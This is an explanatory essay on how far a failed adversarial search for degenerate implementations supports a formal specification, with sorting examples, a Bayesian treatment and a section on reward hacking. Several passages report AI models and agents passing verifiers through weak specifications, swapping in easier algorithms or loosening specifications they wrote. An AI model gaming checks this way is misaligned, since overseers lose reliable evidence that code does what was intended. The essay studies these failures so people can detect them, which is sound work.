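# How much a failed search for degenerate implementations shows about a formal specification

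## What a specification promises and what the search looks for

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as a written specification requires. A proof covers every input the specification mentions, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. For decades, writing these proofs took so much labour that only a few projects used the method, among them an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Language models have reduced that labour because they can now write a program and its proof together. But the proof still covers only what the specification requires, and people derive specifications from intentions that are stated in ordinary language or not written down at all. One way to test a specification is to have an adversarial generator, usually another model, search for programs that satisfy it but are plainly not what anyone wanted. If the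 search finds none, the people relying on the specification have to decide how much more to trust it.

### The parts of a verified program

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as an expression of the intent in a formal language. It has a signature, which fixes the function's name and the types of data it takes and returns, and conditions. The *precondition* states which inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* states which outputs are acceptable for those inputs. The *implementation* is the code that runs. The *proof* is a formal argument that the code meets the conditions, and a *verifier* checks it. In Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust programs), the author supplies hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver does the rest. Lean relies more on proofs that spell out their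 steps.

A function that sorts a list of whole numbers has to handle any list, so it needs no precondition. Suppose its postcondition requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list contains no two elements in the wrong order, so a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this postcondition, and the verifier correctly accepts it.

Something similar happened with GenProg, a program-repair system that evolved changes to faulty code and kept those that passed more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from research on evolutionary computation, reports that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. The tests measured whether the output was in order, which an empty list always is. The same program would also have passed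 formal verification against that condition.

The obvious repair is to require that the output be as long as the input. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a programming tutorial, tries this against an imaginary malicious colleague, who responds by repeating the first element as many times as necessary. A list of zeros of the right length would do as well. Another natural repair, requiring the same members in input and output, appears in F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on proving the Quicksort algorithm correct, which points out that a program could still keep only one copy of a repeated number. Even length and membership together are not enough. For the input [3, 1, 3] the successive postconditions leave these openings:

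| The output must be in ascending order and … | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| (nothing more) | [ ] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| have the same members as the input | [1, 3] |
| have the same length and the same members | [1, 1, 3] |
| contain each element the same number of times | none; only [1, 3, 3] passes |

The last condition makes the output a rearrangement of the input, and a list of whole numbers has exactly one rearrangement in ascending order.

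People who are looking for gaps of this size can also miss them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements common to two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and it forbade repeats. It did not require every common element to occur in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong".

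### When a specification is adequate

A specification can be compared exactly with an intent if both are treated as relations, meaning sets of pairs (*x*, *y*) of an input *x* and an output *y*. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way. Let *F* be the set of pairs that the formal specification accepts and *I* the set that the intent accepts. The specification is adequate when *F* = *I*. Successfully verifying a program *p* shows that (*x*, *p*(*x*)) lies in *F* for every input *x*, but people wanted to know whether it lies in *I*.

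A specification is *too weak* if *F* contains a pair outside *I*, so that a wrong program may pass, and *too strong* if *I* contains a pair outside *F*, so that a right program may fail. A specification that requires only "strictly ascending order" has both faults. It accepts the empty list as a sorting of [3, 1, 3] and rejects the correct answer, because the two 3s are equal. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate each fault separately, using a function that must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. One candidate postcondition accepts any position at which the number occurs. Another does not allow −1, the required answer when the number is absent.

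If a specification is too weak but some program can meet it, then some wrong program can meet it too. Given a program that satisfies the specification and a pair (*x*₀, *y*₀) that is in *F* but not in *I*, changing only the program's output on *x*₀ to *y*₀ produces a program that still satisfies the specification but violates the intent. A search therefore always has a wrong program to find, although a program that is wrong on one input may not look degenerate, and that word has no agreed formal definition. If a specification is only too strong, every program that satisfies it is acceptable, so a search for degenerate implementations cannot detect the fault, and its failure is no evidence that the fault is absent. The fault shows up, if at all, when a correct program fails to verify.

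If the sorting function has its full postcondition but also a precondition that the input already be in ascending order, a program that returns its input unchanged will verify, because the postcondition need not hold on inputs that the precondition excludes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, accordingly read a specification as an implication, which accepts (*x*, *y*) if *x* fails the precondition or *y* meets the postcondition. On that reading, an over-narrow precondition enlarges *F* and makes the specification too weak. The intent has to be read in the same way, as accepting any output on an input that the program was never meant to handle. Agarwal and colleagues count only pairs whose input meets the precondition, so under their definition an over-narrow precondition shrinks *F*. The implication suits the study of searches better, because it matches what an attacker can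 get past the verifier.

Papers use "sound" and "complete" for the two directions of error, but they differ on which word refers to which direction and on what they compare the specification with. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a generated specification with a trusted reference specification, whereas Huang and colleagues compare it with the program.

| Work | Compares the specification with | "Sound" | "Complete" |
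|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | the informal problem | not too weak | not too strong |
| Wang and colleagues | a reference specification | not too weak | not too strong |
| Lahiri | correct behaviour, sampled by tests | not too strong | not too weak |
| Huang and colleagues | the existing program | accepts all that the program does | accepts nothing else |

The first two rows match only in general terms. Wang and colleagues use the implication, so they call a precondition that excludes legitimate inputs "unsound", whereas Agarwal and colleagues call it "incomplete".

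The terms "weak" and "strong" can also mislead. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if it admits more than one output for some input, and strong if it admits exactly one for each. This can be checked without knowing what anyone intended, so it is a different property from adequacy, which depends on intent. A specification for sorting people by surname is weak if it leaves the order of two Smiths open, but that may be what the user wants. A specification for sorting numbers that requires descending order is strong, but it is wrong if the user wanted ascending order.

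### Why AI-written code raises the question

A human programmer given the one-line sorting specification will almost certainly write a sort, because the programmer knows what sorting is for and fills in what the specification leaves out. A model optimised to pass the verifier, through training or repeated retries, has much less reason to do so, and often has no information beyond the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training environment in which the model writes both code and proof against a specification that is the only statement of the program's purpose. Bursuc and colleagues, whose benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, also withheld the natural-language descriptions in their main experiments.

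They also inspected a sample of the successes by hand, five for each combination of language and data source. Where Dafny specifications were weak, the models had given trivial solutions. Across Dafny, Verus and Lean, roughly 9% of the specifications behind the inspected successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models had solved the task as written in these cases, so they had not cheated. The sample is small, and it probably over-represents specifications that are easy to satisfy because it contains only successes.

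A model may also use its freedom to choose the program without returning a wrong answer. *Vero* (2026), a study of agents that build verified software repositories, compares having agents prove properties of a fixed program with letting them choose the program as well. An audit found at least five cases in which an agent had replaced the reference algorithm with one that was easier to reason about. Across those five cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications when they could choose the code and 201 when they could not. In one case the replacement listed every permutation and picked the best. A sorting program could likewise satisfy even the full postcondition by trying every rearrangement until it found an ascending one, though for ten distinct numbers it might have to try 3,628,800 of them. Whether that counts against the specification depends on whether speed was part of the intent.

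The problem is worse when the model that writes the code also writes the specification. A postcondition that is always true verifies against any program, so loosening the specification makes the verifier more likely to accept the file. Wang and colleagues generated 13,716 Verus files, each containing a specification, code and a proof. Besides running the verifier, they checked the files for vacuous conditions, behaviour on sample inputs and outputs, and equivalence with a reference. These three checks raised no flags on 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted. The rest are not all faulty, since the equivalence check may flag a file only because an attempted proof failed.

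A weak specification causes problems even if the current program happens to be correct. Huang and colleagues point out that verifiers check each part of a larger system using only the specifications of the functions it calls, not their code. Code that relies on the sorting function to return the same elements it was given cannot be proved correct if the specification guarantees only ascending order. And if a model later rewrites the function, only the specification constrains the new version.

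### Three parties and a failed search

These pressures are why the work is divided among three parties. The first, a person or a model, writes the specification from the intent. The second writes the code and the proof and must return the specification unaltered; the environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* compares the returned text with the original and catches any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. The third, the adversarial generator, tries to produce a program and a proof that the verifier accepts even though the program defeats the evident purpose of the specification. If it succeeds, the first party amends the specification and the generator tries again. For the sorting function, the generator first finds a program that returns the empty list, so the first party adds a condition on length. The generator then finds a program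 that returns a list of zeros, and once the first party requires each element to occur as often in the output as in the input, a third round finds nothing.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) built an early attacker of this kind into a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus. Its "exploit model" works from the generated specification and tries simple, often trivial solutions, such as returning an empty array. If one of them verifies, the system discards the translation. A single language model fills all the roles. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated them. Six models wrote specifications, and a more capable one, GPT-5.3-Codex, attacked them to collect wrong outputs for use as test cases. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that coding agents wrote and proved, goes further. It identifies a mismatch between a specification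 and its published standard as the largest remaining risk, and recommends that independent agents work from the same standard so that they do not inherit one another's assumptions.

A failed search is a run of the adversarial generator that ends without a degenerate implementation. Such a run has at least two explanations. Huang and colleagues face the same ambiguity in their method, which tests a specification against wrong outputs and counts how many it rejects. If it rejects them all, either the specification is accurate or the wrong outputs failed to expose its weaknesses. Choosing between such explanations requires at least four facts about the run.

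A report of a failed search has to identify the generator. Silva and colleagues use a tool that makes small changes to an existing program and keeps the variants that still verify, so it searches only near that program, whereas a language model can write one from scratch. The generator's skill at proof also matters, because the search fails if the generator produces a degenerate program but cannot prove that it meets the specification. A failed search by the nine off-the-shelf models that Bursuc and colleagues tested in 2025 would therefore have shown less about a specification in Lean than about one in Dafny. The best single model in each language solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks but only 17.9% of the Lean tasks, and 82% of the Dafny tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one of the nine.

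The search's budget of attempts, time or money also matters, as does the reason the search stopped. Silva and colleagues' tool may stop because it has applied every kind of change it supports or because it has run out of time. Only the first means that it has searched everything it can reach.

Searches also differ in whether the generator is given only the specification or also the description the author worked from, a reference implementation, or examples of earlier exploits. With only the sorting specification, the generator must infer that the function is meant to sort. Adding the description gives it more information about the purpose, but it may then repeat the author's misreading of that description.

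Last, the report must explain what the experimenters counted as a success. Lahiri observes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so every automatic criterion is a substitute for the user's judgment. Aggarwal and colleagues counted any trivial solution that verified. Bai and colleagues required an output that the specification accepted but that differed from a reference implementation's. Silva and colleagues require a second verified program and an input on which it gives a different output from the first. One of their cases is a function that computes how many rungs a ladder is missing, with a postcondition that required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole body with `return 0`, whereas the original returned 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

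The result of applying a criterion like this depends on which inputs the experimenters try. Suppose the sorting specification requires ascending order and the same members as the input, and the generator submits a program that sorts the list and drops duplicates. If no test list contains duplicates, the program's output always matches that of a correct sort, and the experimenters record a failed search even though the program exposes a fault in the specification.

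## Why "degenerate implementation" has no formal definition

A degenerate implementation satisfies the specification but violates the intent behind it. A verifier can check whether an implementation satisfies the specification, but formally checking whether it violates the intent would require a formal statement of that intent. Anyone who had such a statement could use it as the specification and would not need the search. Experimenters therefore rely on substitutes for a definition, and their choice of substitute affects what a failed search shows.

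### The circularity argument

We can make the argument exact using the set *I* from the previous section, which contains the input-output pairs that the intent allows. Suppose we have a complete formal test for degeneracy. Given any specification and any program *p* that satisfies it, the test flags *p* exactly when some pair (*x*, *p*(*x*)) lies outside *I*. To learn whether the intent allows the output *y*₀ for the input *x*₀, we can take a correct program, change only its output on *x*₀ to *y*₀, and submit it with a specification that accepts every output. The altered program satisfies that specification, and its other pairs all lie in *I*, so the test flags it exactly when (*x*₀, *y*₀) lies outside *I*. Repeating this for every pair recovers the whole of *I*.

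For example, the test would flag a sort altered to return [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], but not one that returns [1, 3, 3]. A test that classifies every output correctly for every list contains a full definition of sorting.

Benchmark designers can test a specification completely because they have already formalised the intent. In the *CLEVER* benchmark (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a task description, writes a specification in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden specification that people wrote by hand. Each hidden specification took about 25 minutes on average to write and another 15 to review. Outside a benchmark, anyone who already had such a specification would use it rather than test another one against it.

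Even then, the hidden specification may not match the intent. Bursuc and colleagues took one of these handwritten specifications, for a function that sorts a list and removes repeats, and a model satisfied it by returning the empty list. The specification requires that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides are false for every number, so the condition holds.

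One reply to the circularity argument is that "degenerate" means something cruder than "wrong". A sort that fails only on lists of exactly 1,000 elements is wrong, but few people would call it degenerate. A cruder notion can have a formal definition, such as "returns the same output for every input". But a search for programs that meet this definition can find none even when the specification allows the sort that fails on 1,000 elements.

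### Partial tests and recognition by people

The argument rules out a complete formal test, but partial tests are still possible. Some never flag an acceptable program, such as a test for whether a sorting function returns an empty list when the input is not empty. A test like that is a missing clause of the specification, and the author can add it once somebody thinks of it. Other tests sometimes flag acceptable programs. Adding them would make the specification too strong, but a person can use them to decide where to look.

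People can also recognise a bad case without being able to state the rule it breaks. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. When the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, a user who rejects [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] has decided that repeats should not count, without writing a condition. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

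This limits the circularity argument, since a person's judgment need not be formal. But a person can judge only the cases they are shown, and a function usually has more inputs than anyone can inspect. TiCoder also lets users answer "Undef" instead of yes or no. A user may not have decided what the function should do with an empty list or a negative number, and in that case *I* has a gap.

Experimenters can store many such judgments as test cases. Agarwal and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have no access to the full relation *I*, test specifications on inputs and outputs from Codeforces, a programming-competition site. Their tests include inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions, and these exposed faults that the official tests had missed. As the researchers enlarged and diversified the tests, which served as the recogniser, the share of the same specifications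 that passed fell steadily.

### Five working substitutes

The crudest substitute for a formal definition is to flag programs that are very short or return a constant. This would catch an example that Thakur and colleagues use to criticise an earlier benchmark, FVAPPS. The task is to compute the least a candidate must pay to win every vote, when each voter either takes a bribe or votes for free once enough others have voted for the candidate. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all the theorems to be proved, because they require only that the answer not be negative, not exceed the cost of bribing everyone, and equal 0 in some easy cases.

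Some constant programs are correct, however. The remainder when *n*² + *n* is divided by 2 is 0 for every whole number *n*, so the best program for computing it always returns 0. Many wrong programs are also neither short nor constant. If a specification should require the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list but accepts any position, a full binary search for the rightmost one passes both the verifier and the triviality test.

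Silva and colleagues examined 431 Dafny specifications that allow more than one output for some input. For 68.7% of them, replacing the whole program with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, was enough to show this. The others needed a different kind of program. Checking for trivial specifications instead of trivial programs catches much less. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures by a small model, of which 60 were specifications weaker than the reference and only 4 were trivial specifications.

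Experimenters can also compare the candidate with a reference implementation, but then they are using a program as a substitute for the intent. Sometimes they have little alternative. For example, a formal specification of the MD5 checksum has to describe the exact computation, as Thakur and colleagues note, so it is nearly a program already.

A correct program's output may differ from the reference program's. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces small faults into the reference programs for HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python tasks. It counts a faulty program's output as wrong whenever it differs from the reference's, and rejects any specification that provably accepts that output. One HumanEval task asks for an approximate root of a polynomial. The polynomial *x*³ − *x* has the roots −1, 0 and 1, so if the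 reference returns 0, this rule counts 1 as wrong. The specification that Thakur and colleagues wrote for the same task accepts any number at which the polynomial is within a millionth of zero, including 1.

A reference can also share the candidate's mistake. In an example of Lahiri's, a model asked to remove duplicates typically writes code that turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but the user wanted only the numbers that occur once, [1, 3, 4]. If the model's code becomes the reference, comparing it with a candidate that behaves the same way won't reveal the mistake. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) avoids part of this problem by not deriving specifications from an implementation, since the code may be faulty. But it still takes its tests' expected outputs from a reference implementation, which may itself come from a language model.

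Researchers can also make small edits to a trusted program, as Silva and colleagues do. An edited program that passes verification then counts as degenerate if it behaves differently from the original. MutDafny, the editing tool they built on, had 40 kinds of edit, most of which changed one small part of the code. None replaced the whole body of a program or targeted the order of elements in a list.

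Two of the researchers therefore inspected specifications on which the tool had found nothing, and the team added nine kinds of edit. In the benchmark they had inspected, the tool found 8 of the 50 weak specifications only through the new edits, nearly all of them through edits that reorder elements. A catalogue of edits reflects its designers' guesses about which mistakes matter. The reordering edits, for example, can also flag harmless changes. If a function may return a set of names in any order, swapping the first two names does not make it wrong.

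Checking whether two verified programs disagree requires no judgment about which one is right. Disagreement shows only that the specification allows more than one output for some input, so this check cannot expose a specification that allows only one output when that output is wrong. Silva and colleagues found such a case among 218 hand-labelled Dafny methods. The specification had been labelled weak, but the tool proved that it allowed only one output for each input. On inspection, that output did not match the description, so the human label was right about the intent.

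The opposite error, flagging a disagreement that does not matter, is common when the task description is loose. Allamanis and Yin (2025) studied it in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*. Their system, ProbeGen, gives a language model the code of two programs for the same task and asks for inputs that make them behave differently. It runs both programs on those inputs and returns the results to the model. If the outputs agree, it asks for more inputs. Allamanis and Yin generated about 10,000 programs for a benchmark of Python tasks and used ProbeGen to compare them with the benchmark's own solutions.

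Many of the differences that ProbeGen found were harmless. One task asked for a list of positions without specifying their order, so one program returned [3, 4] and another returned [4, 3]. Other differences involved inputs that the task description had not mentioned. Programs for a task about a class of students disagreed when the number of students was negative. Two tests for prime numbers might likewise differ on a negative number, with one raising an error and the other returning "false".

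To discard these cases, Allamanis and Yin added an LLM judge, which received the task description, the input and both outputs, and decided whether the difference was important. They instructed it to ignore differences on inputs that break an unstated precondition, and differences in output that do not matter for the problem. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 77.1% of the judge's "important" verdicts. Its common errors included cases where it is hard to see that an input breaks a rule, such as a rule that a graph contains at most one cycle.

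An LLM judge can also miss real faults. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, one judge missed 26% of the failures that running the specifications on test cases had caught. This figure excludes any faults that both the judge and the tests missed.

Human verdicts do not settle every case either. Allamanis and Yin agreed well but not fully, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. In one contentious case, two programs counted how often a piece of text occurs, ignoring capitalization. They gave different answers for some Greek text because capital sigma has two lower-case forms and only one program used both. Allamanis and Yin point out that this difference may be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for several languages. The programs and the description are the same in both situations, so the verdict depends on what the programs are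 used for.

### Freedom left on purpose

Sorting records by a key shows why no amount of skill in the recogniser removes this difficulty. Suppose each record has a number and a letter, and a function has to sort the records by number. For the input (2, a), (1, b), (2, c), two outputs are in order:

- (1, b), (2, a), (2, c)
- (1, b), (2, c), (2, a)

The first keeps the records with equal keys in their original order. A sort that always does this is called *stable*.

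Two users might write the same specification for a sort, requiring that the keys ascend and that the output be a rearrangement of the input. One user needs only the median key, so the order of records with equal keys doesn't matter. The other has already sorted a list of purchases by date and now sorts it by customer, expecting each customer's purchases to stay in date order. An unstable sort can meet the specification and still scramble the dates.

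Suppose two users write the same sorting specification, and the adversarial generator submits an unstable sort with a valid proof. One user left the order of equal keys open on purpose, so the program is fine. The other forgot to require stability, so the program exposes the omission. A test that examines only the specification and the program gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same answer and will be wrong for one of the users.

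Functions that find a shortest path raise the same problem. If two routes are equally short, a specification that accepts either suits a user who only wants to arrive, but is too weak for one who needs the same route every day.

Giving the recogniser the task description helps only if the description covers the point in question. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written code and specifications in Lean, has a separate category for pairs of specifications that are not equivalent although neither has a bug, and attributes these mismatches to authoring choices. Two competent authors can settle a point that the description leaves open in different ways and both be right.

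The recogniser's treatment of ties therefore affects whether a search can fail. If it counts every tie as a fault, the search will keep succeeding against the record-sorting specification until the author requires stability. That makes the specification too strong for the first user, because it rules out fast sorting methods that are not stable. If the recogniser ignores the order of equal keys, the search will fail even though the specification has a gap that matters to the second user. A proof that the specification allows only one output avoids this choice, but is possible only when the specification leaves nothing open.

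Authors can reduce the problem by writing their decisions into the description, for example that records with equal keys may come in any order. The recogniser can then compare the program with those decisions. But this does not help with omissions, because authors cannot write down a point they did not notice.

### Qualities outside the specification

A program can return the right output for every input and still be unacceptable. For example, a sort that tries every rearrangement is too slow for all but short lists, but a specification that only relates inputs to outputs does not distinguish it from a fast sort, even if *F* equals *I* exactly.

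What counts as an output depends on the verification language. Dafny accepts a method only if the method terminates whenever its precondition holds, and Silva and colleagues count the final contents of any memory the method may modify as part of its output. A program that runs forever, or that overwrites memory it has not declared modifiable, therefore fails to verify. Yang and colleagues use narrower specifications, which describe only the relation between input and output and leave out run-time errors and memory layout.

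Secrets can leak through running time. Suppose a function compares a typed password with the stored one and stops at the first character that differs. It returns the same "yes" or "no" as a function that always compares every character, but an attacker who times it can learn how many leading characters were right. A postcondition on the result of a single run cannot express the requirement that running time reveal nothing about the stored password, because that requirement is about pairs of runs with different stored passwords.

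Random behaviour also makes degeneracy hard to define. A function for shuffling cards might have the postcondition that the output be a rearrangement of the input. A program that always returns the cards in their original order satisfies it. No single output is wrong, because a fair shuffle occasionally produces that order too, but the distribution of outputs over many runs is wrong. Silva and colleagues exclude programs with random outputs from their analysis.

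An author can add some of these qualities to the specification, for example by including the number of steps taken in the output. That requires a formal model of how to count steps, and the author must first realise that speed matters. The recogniser likewise misses any quality it does not compare. Allamanis and Yin's probes do not compare memory use, and they warn that side effects may go unnoticed without careful isolation and checking. An adversarial generator could produce a program that leaks a password, and a recogniser that compares only return values would not detect the leak.

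### The corresponding definition for rewards

Research on reinforcement learning has a similar problem and does have a formal definition for it. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores behaviour, and training looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that scores well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let *J*₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π can expect and *J*₂(π) the proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

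*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the others. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward, so the proxy reverses the ranking.

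This definition is exact because it takes the true reward as given. It classifies a pair of rewards, so nobody can apply it to a proxy alone, just as nobody can tell from *F* alone whether *F* = *I*. Later definitions have the same structure. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes that definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's model of its environment, which it compares with the environment's true behaviour.

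When applied to programs, the definition from Skalse and colleagues can even fail to cover the standard example of a degenerate implementation. Suppose a program gets a proxy reward of 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and a true reward of 1 if it meets the intent and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires only ascending order, a correct sort and a program that returns an empty list both get a proxy reward of 1. This tie does not count as hacking because the definition requires a strict reversal, in which one program has the higher proxy reward and the other has the higher true reward. Every correct sort satisfies this specification, so no pair of individual programs produces a reversal, and the specification counts as unhackable.

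Once the choice of program can be random, the proxy reward and the true reward can rank two generators in opposite orders. Suppose one generator always submits the empty-list program, and another submits a correct sort nine times out of ten and otherwise a program that violates the specification. The first has the higher expected proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but the lower expected true reward, 0 against 0.9. This agrees with a theorem of Skalse and colleagues. When the policies include all random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

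The theory of reward hacking explains much about how a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward, but it does not supply the true reward. For a specification, the true reward would be a formal statement of intent, which the search was meant to do without.

### What "none found" means

The figures from Allamanis and Yin show how much the recogniser alone can change a result. ProbeGen found a difference from the reference solution in about 43% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. The LLM judge dismissed the differences it considered harmless, which left 24.3% of the programs. After correcting for the judge's error rate, Allamanis and Yin estimate that 18.7% differed in a way that mattered.

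For about 19% of these programs, the search found a difference but the final record listed none. Most of the differences involving negative numbers of students were recorded this way. Allamanis and Yin consider this reasonable for evaluating a model's programming ability, but add that such differences could cause faults in real software.

"None found" therefore always means "none that this recogniser would flag". A report of a failed search is more useful if it includes the recogniser's rule and the verified programs that the recogniser dismissed, because readers with a different use in mind can then reassess those programs.

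## How far a failed search should raise confidence

Even a search with a perfect recogniser can miss a fault. The less likely such a miss was, the more a failed search should raise confidence in the specification. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the amount.

### Bayes' rule for a failed search

Let *p* be the probability, judged before the search, that the specification is adequate. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a degenerate implementation when the specification is inadequate. Assume for now that the search never flags an acceptable program, so that it always fails against an adequate specification. A failed search can then come about in two ways. Either the specification is adequate, which has probability *p*, or it is inadequate and the search missed the fault, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1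 − *d*). The new probability of adequacy is the first of these as a share of the total:

P(adequate | failed search) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

Suppose *p* is 0.8, so 800 of 1,000 specifications are adequate and 200 are not. A search with *d* = 0.5 exposes 100 of the 200. The other 900 searches fail, and 800 of those are on adequate specifications, so a failed search raises the probability of adequacy from 0.8 to 0.89. With *d* = 0.9, only 820 searches fail, and the probability rises to 0.98. With *d* = 0, all 1,000 fail, and the probability stays at 0.8.

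A prior of 0.8 is not far-fetched. About a quarter of the specifications in Bursuc and colleagues' small hand-inspected sample were too weak or badly translated. Other priors give quite different results:

| Probability of adequacy before the search | After failure, *d* = 0.5 | After failure, *d* = 0.9 | After failure, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 89% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
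| 95% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A failed search multiplies the odds that the specification is adequate by the likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − *d*). At *p* = 0.8 the odds start at 4 to 1. A failed search with *d* = 0.5 doubles them to 8 to 1, and one with *d* = 0.9 multiplies them by 10, to 40 to 1.

The ratio rises steeply as *d* approaches 1, from 10 at *d* = 0.9 to 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. If experimenters know only that their search catches between 90% and 99% of faults, they know the strength of their evidence only to within a factor of ten.

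### What false alarms change

If a specification is adequate, every program that satisfies it returns acceptable outputs. Leaving aside qualities such as speed, any alarm is then the recogniser's mistake, for example because it objects to the order of names in a list whose order does not matter. Let *a* be the probability that a search against an adequate specification ends in a false alarm, and let *d* now include every alarm against an inadequate specification, even one raised for the wrong reason. The likelihood ratio of a failed search becomes

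(1 − *a*) / (1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.3, the ratio falls from 10 to 7, and a prior of 0.8 rises to 0.97 instead of 0.98. The difference is larger for a weaker search. With *d* = 0.5 and the same *a*, the ratio is only 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.85 instead of 0.89. If *a* equals *d*, a failed search provides no information.

If *a* exceeds *d*, a failed search should lower confidence. This could happen with a recogniser that raises an alarm whenever two verified programs disagree. An adequate specification that leaves the order of names open will easily set it off, but a specification that requires a single wrong output for each input never will.

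False alarms matter more when the search succeeds. With *p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.3, the specification still has a 57% chance of being adequate after an alarm, so someone has to examine the flagged program before amending the specification. Filtering the alarms with an LLM judge or by hand reduces *a*, but it also reduces *d* if it dismisses real faults.

### Which faults the search can find

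A single figure for *d* averages over faults of very different kinds, and the search has no chance against some of them.

| Fault | Example | Can the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | Sorting: the output need only be in ascending order | Yes |
| Precondition excludes legitimate inputs | Sorting: covers only lists that are already in order | Only if the recogniser tries the excluded inputs |
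| Precondition admits too much | Largest number in a list: empty lists are allowed | No |
| Postcondition too strong | Sorting: the output must be strictly ascending | No |
| Requirement that nobody wrote down | Sorting purchases by customer: each customer's purchases must stay in date order | Only by someone who knows of the requirement |

The over-narrow precondition admits only sorted lists, so a program that returns its input unchanged will verify. If the recogniser draws its test inputs from that precondition, every test list is already sorted and every output is right. The tests can expose the fault only if their inputs come from somewhere else, such as the task description.

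The third and fourth faults can make a search fail for a misleading reason. An empty list has no largest number, so if the specification requires the output to belong to the list, no program can satisfy it. The adversarial generator then fails for the same reason an honest programmer would. Verifying one correct program before the search rules this out.

The generator may well submit an unstable sort that scrambles the dates, but a recogniser that lacks the unwritten requirement will not flag it. Similarly, if the generator misreads the description in the same way as the specification's author, the search will almost never detect the resulting fault.

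These differences affect which faults are most likely to remain after a failed search. The invented figures below illustrate this by dividing the 20% prior chance of a fault among four kinds. A weak postcondition counts as an "unwritten requirement" if the description does not mention the missing condition.

| State of the specification | Detection rate | Probability before | Probability after a failed search |
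|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | – | 80% | 90.2% |
| Weak postcondition | 0.9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Precondition excludes legitimate inputs | 0.5 | 4% | 2.3% |
| Too strong in either part | 0 | 3% | 3.4% |
| Unwritten requirement | 0.1 | 3% | 3.0% |

The overall detection rate here is about 0.57. Weak postconditions made up half of the doubt before the search and about a ninth afterwards. The chance that the specification is too strong rose slightly, because the search made other explanations less likely but gave no evidence against this one.

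Repeating the search therefore achieves less than the first figure for *d* suggests. A second search with the same detection rates, even if fully independent, would catch only about 25% of the faults that the first missed. If it also failed, the probability of adequacy would rise from 90.2% to 92.5%. Further repetitions cannot raise the probability above 96.4%, because the search cannot detect specifications that are too strong.

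### Absence of evidence and severe tests

Failing to find something can be evidence that it is absent, despite "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a slogan debated by philosophers of science. Elliott Sober argues this in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) using the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. His main example is the failure to find a fossil intermediate between two living species. This can be evidence against their having a common ancestor, but it may be extremely weak, since most animals leave no fossils. Likewise, if a search for degenerate implementations raises no false alarms, any detection rate *d* above zero makes its failure some evidence that the specification is adequate, but at *d* = 0.001 the likelihood ratio is only 1.001.

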